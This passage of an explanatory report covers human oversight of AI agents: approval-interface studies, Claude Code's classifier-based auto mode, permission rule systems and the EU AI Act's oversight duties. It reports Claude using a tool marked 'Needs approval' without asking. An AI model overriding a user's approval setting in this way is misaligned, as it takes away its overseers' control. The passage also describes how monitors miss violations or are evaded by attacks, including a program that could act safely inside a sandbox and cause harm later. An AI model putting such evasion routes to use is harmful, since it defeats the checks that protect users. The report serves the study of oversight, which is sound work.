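People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the gain came from accepting all 24 right answers instead of 22.

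When participants missed an error, however, they were more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. With so few participants, this difference is only just distinguishable from chance, but it is worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

The green ticks may partly explain participants' extra confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. The new design made the agent's claims easier to read but didn't verify them. Ticks based on independent evidence might justify the extra confidence, but the study didn't test any. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the two displays.

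### Approving one action at a time

Hossain and colleagues built an approval interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, whose evidence comes from a trusted recorder rather than from the agent. It shows the user's original restriction in their own words, the exact action, and what the action would do in light of earlier steps, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. The interface leaves the person to judge whether the action violates the restriction, and lets them open the records behind the described effect.

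Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each tried one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Comprehension | Median time | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
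| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points between the first interface and the third. The third interface added the restriction and the log together, so the study can't separate their effects. It's quite possible that much of the reduction came from reminding people of the words "summary totals only", and a reminder is far easier to display than a log.

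The gain from organizing the same facts is less certain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for task type and other factors, the difference was −7.9 percentage points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8), so the ledger may have helped a lot or not at all. It saved about five seconds per decision. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with each display.

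But compared with the short description, the ledger also doubled the time per decision, raised the reported workload by more than half, and led people to refuse 17 of 120 legitimate requests instead of ten. If only ten of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the same rates held, switching from the short description to the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions, block about 58 more legitimate ones, and take nearly five more hours. The rates probably wouldn't hold in practice, because people who rarely see an unsafe request tend to stop looking for one.

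The software behind the ledger can also block actions without a person's involvement. Hossain and colleagues set it to block any action that it classified as a violation or couldn't assess, then ran two small open-weight models through 120 attacks each. Unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks.

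That looks much better than the volunteers' results, although the tests were different. The automatic gate also depends heavily on good records. When the researchers removed some of the records, the monitor detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. It also blocked whatever it couldn't assess, so the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. Attacks designed to evade the monitor raised the number of unsafe actions that got through from six to 12. The gate also needs a stated restriction to enforce, so it would give little help to a user who never mentioned that the raw rows were confidential.

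The volunteers saw correct statements, so the ledger's results depend on the monitor working. In a real product, a violation that the monitor missed would not appear in the statement, which might make people more likely to approve it. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the gate settle clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a person, with any missing evidence marked, but they haven't tested this.

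### Letting a classifier decide

The main commercial alternative is to show people far fewer prompts. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. File reads, and edits inside the project, normally skip this review, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go through it. According to Anthropic, a fast first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower pass reasons about the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

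In the design Anthropic described, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence whether the classifier approves an action, and text planted on a web page doesn't reach it. The drawback is that if the agent runs a script already in the project, the classifier may receive only the script's name, even if the agent has just read the contents.

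Anthropic argues for auto mode largely on the grounds that people review prompts poorly. In its experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the classifier would have allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

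Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Nearly all of this protection came from the models' own resistance rather than from auto mode, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with no approval step at all.

Anthropic has also published weaker results. In an early test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked a later version, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The strengthened classifier still missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks. Anthropic conceded in its first account that auto mode was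 arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

Independent tests of auto mode have been less favourable. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it with other companies' models and found harm in 62.7% of tasks in which a tool hid harmful code. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller set of calls and found that auto mode left about 30% of unneeded privilege open, compared with 8% to 13% for four other systems.

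Auto mode has nevertheless become the normal way to use Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on March 24 and announced general availability on July 10. It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, in the terminal and VS Code, unless a user or administrator chooses otherwise. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this on November 12. Runs started from scripts still begin in manual mode, as do sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

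A classifier does better when it has a record of what a command does. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed container with no network connection and records which files the command reads and changes. A model then receives a short report and either accepts the result or restores the container to its earlier state. Caper's results support Weng's view that a good checker would probably need to watch programs as they run.

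The test of Caper used 102 tasks with harmful code hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless copy that used the same command. Without Caper's report, the same model allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless copies, so it was strict but often couldn't tell which tasks were dangerous. With the report, it allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless copies. None of the attacks tried to evade Caper, but a program that recognized the container could behave well there and cause harm later. Anything sent over a network also can't be undone, so the method suits local work best.

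In Yan's simulated day of errands, people who saw fewer prompts did not refuse more of the actions that went beyond the user's request. One group decided on all 18 actions. For another, a model allowed eight and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. This second group approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the first group. The day was short, so the first group may not have had time to tire of prompts. Even so, a model that refers the right actions to a person doesn't ensure that the person refuses them.

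### Rules that the user sets in advance

A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules before the day began, which should have made some later decisions unnecessary. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the prompts came, this group approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the request.

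Overall, the group with rules stopped 39.6% of the excessive actions, compared with 53.9% for the group with the model and 59.6% for the group that approved everything individually. Only the difference between the group with rules and the group that approved everything individually remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. People may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the experiment can't show that.

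Research prototypes offer many other kinds of rule. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems in which permissions depend on the individual user, and tried five commercial agents. They distinguish how a person states a policy from how the software enforces it.

Some systems accept rules in ordinary language, and others offer a short menu or require something closer to programming. Ordinary language is easiest for the user, but the software has to interpret it, usually with a model. Several systems instead have a model predict the rules from the user's request. That saves the user effort, but they may never learn what the agent is allowed to do.

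With fixed enforcement, ordinary code compares each action with the policy. It gives the same answer every time, and planted text can't change how it applies the policy. But it needs precise rules, and it can't stop dangers the rules don't cover. With model-based enforcement, another model judges whether an action complies, so the rules can be loosely worded, such as "don't share anything confidential". But the model's answer may vary from one run to the next, and an attacker may be able to influence it.

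Good enforcement doesn't make up for badly fitting rules. Sharma and colleagues compared Progent and CaMeL, two systems that enforce their policies with ordinary code. With the same model helping to make the decisions, the systems left similar amounts of unneeded privilege open, about 10% for Progent and 9% for CaMeL. Progent didn't reduce the agent's overall task completion, while CaMeL reduced it from 86.6% to 64.9%.

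None of the 21 systems combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents were better at this, but mostly left users to choose between frequent prompts and a model they had little control over.

The survey also found a settings menu that didn't match what the system did. Michael and Roesner had set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude used it to create an email draft without asking, and the technical record marked the call as not requiring approval. When asked, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A person who chose that setting would reasonably expect a prompt, and the only stricter option in the menu was to block the tool. An email draft is fairly harmless, and the product may have changed since the tests in May and June 2026.

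### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can get a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. An ordinary coding agent usually wouldn't be considered high-risk, but a general-purpose agent that a company set up to rank job candidates could well be.

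The Act requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with suitable interface tools. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
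- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These duties were due to apply to the listed sensitive uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

An approval prompt alone would probably not be enough. It lets a person refuse one action before it happens, which meets part of the fourth requirement, but it doesn't let them stop an agent between prompts or see actions that run without one. A prompt that shows only the next step is also little help with anomalies that build up over several steps. In the ledger study, people who saw a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Overreliance is even harder to address, since people in the HAT-Lab experiment missed most attacks even when a warning interrupted their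 work.

The Act doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch, so regulators and courts will have to decide what "effectively" means for agents. It also doesn't require a person to approve every action, and a provider could reasonably use a classifier for routine ones. But a classifier doesn't satisfy the duty to make human oversight possible. The provider would still need to give overseers a reliable record, a way to stop the agent and, where possible, a way to reverse its actions. The organization using the system also has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so it can't leave the job to whoever is at the keyboard when the prompt appears.
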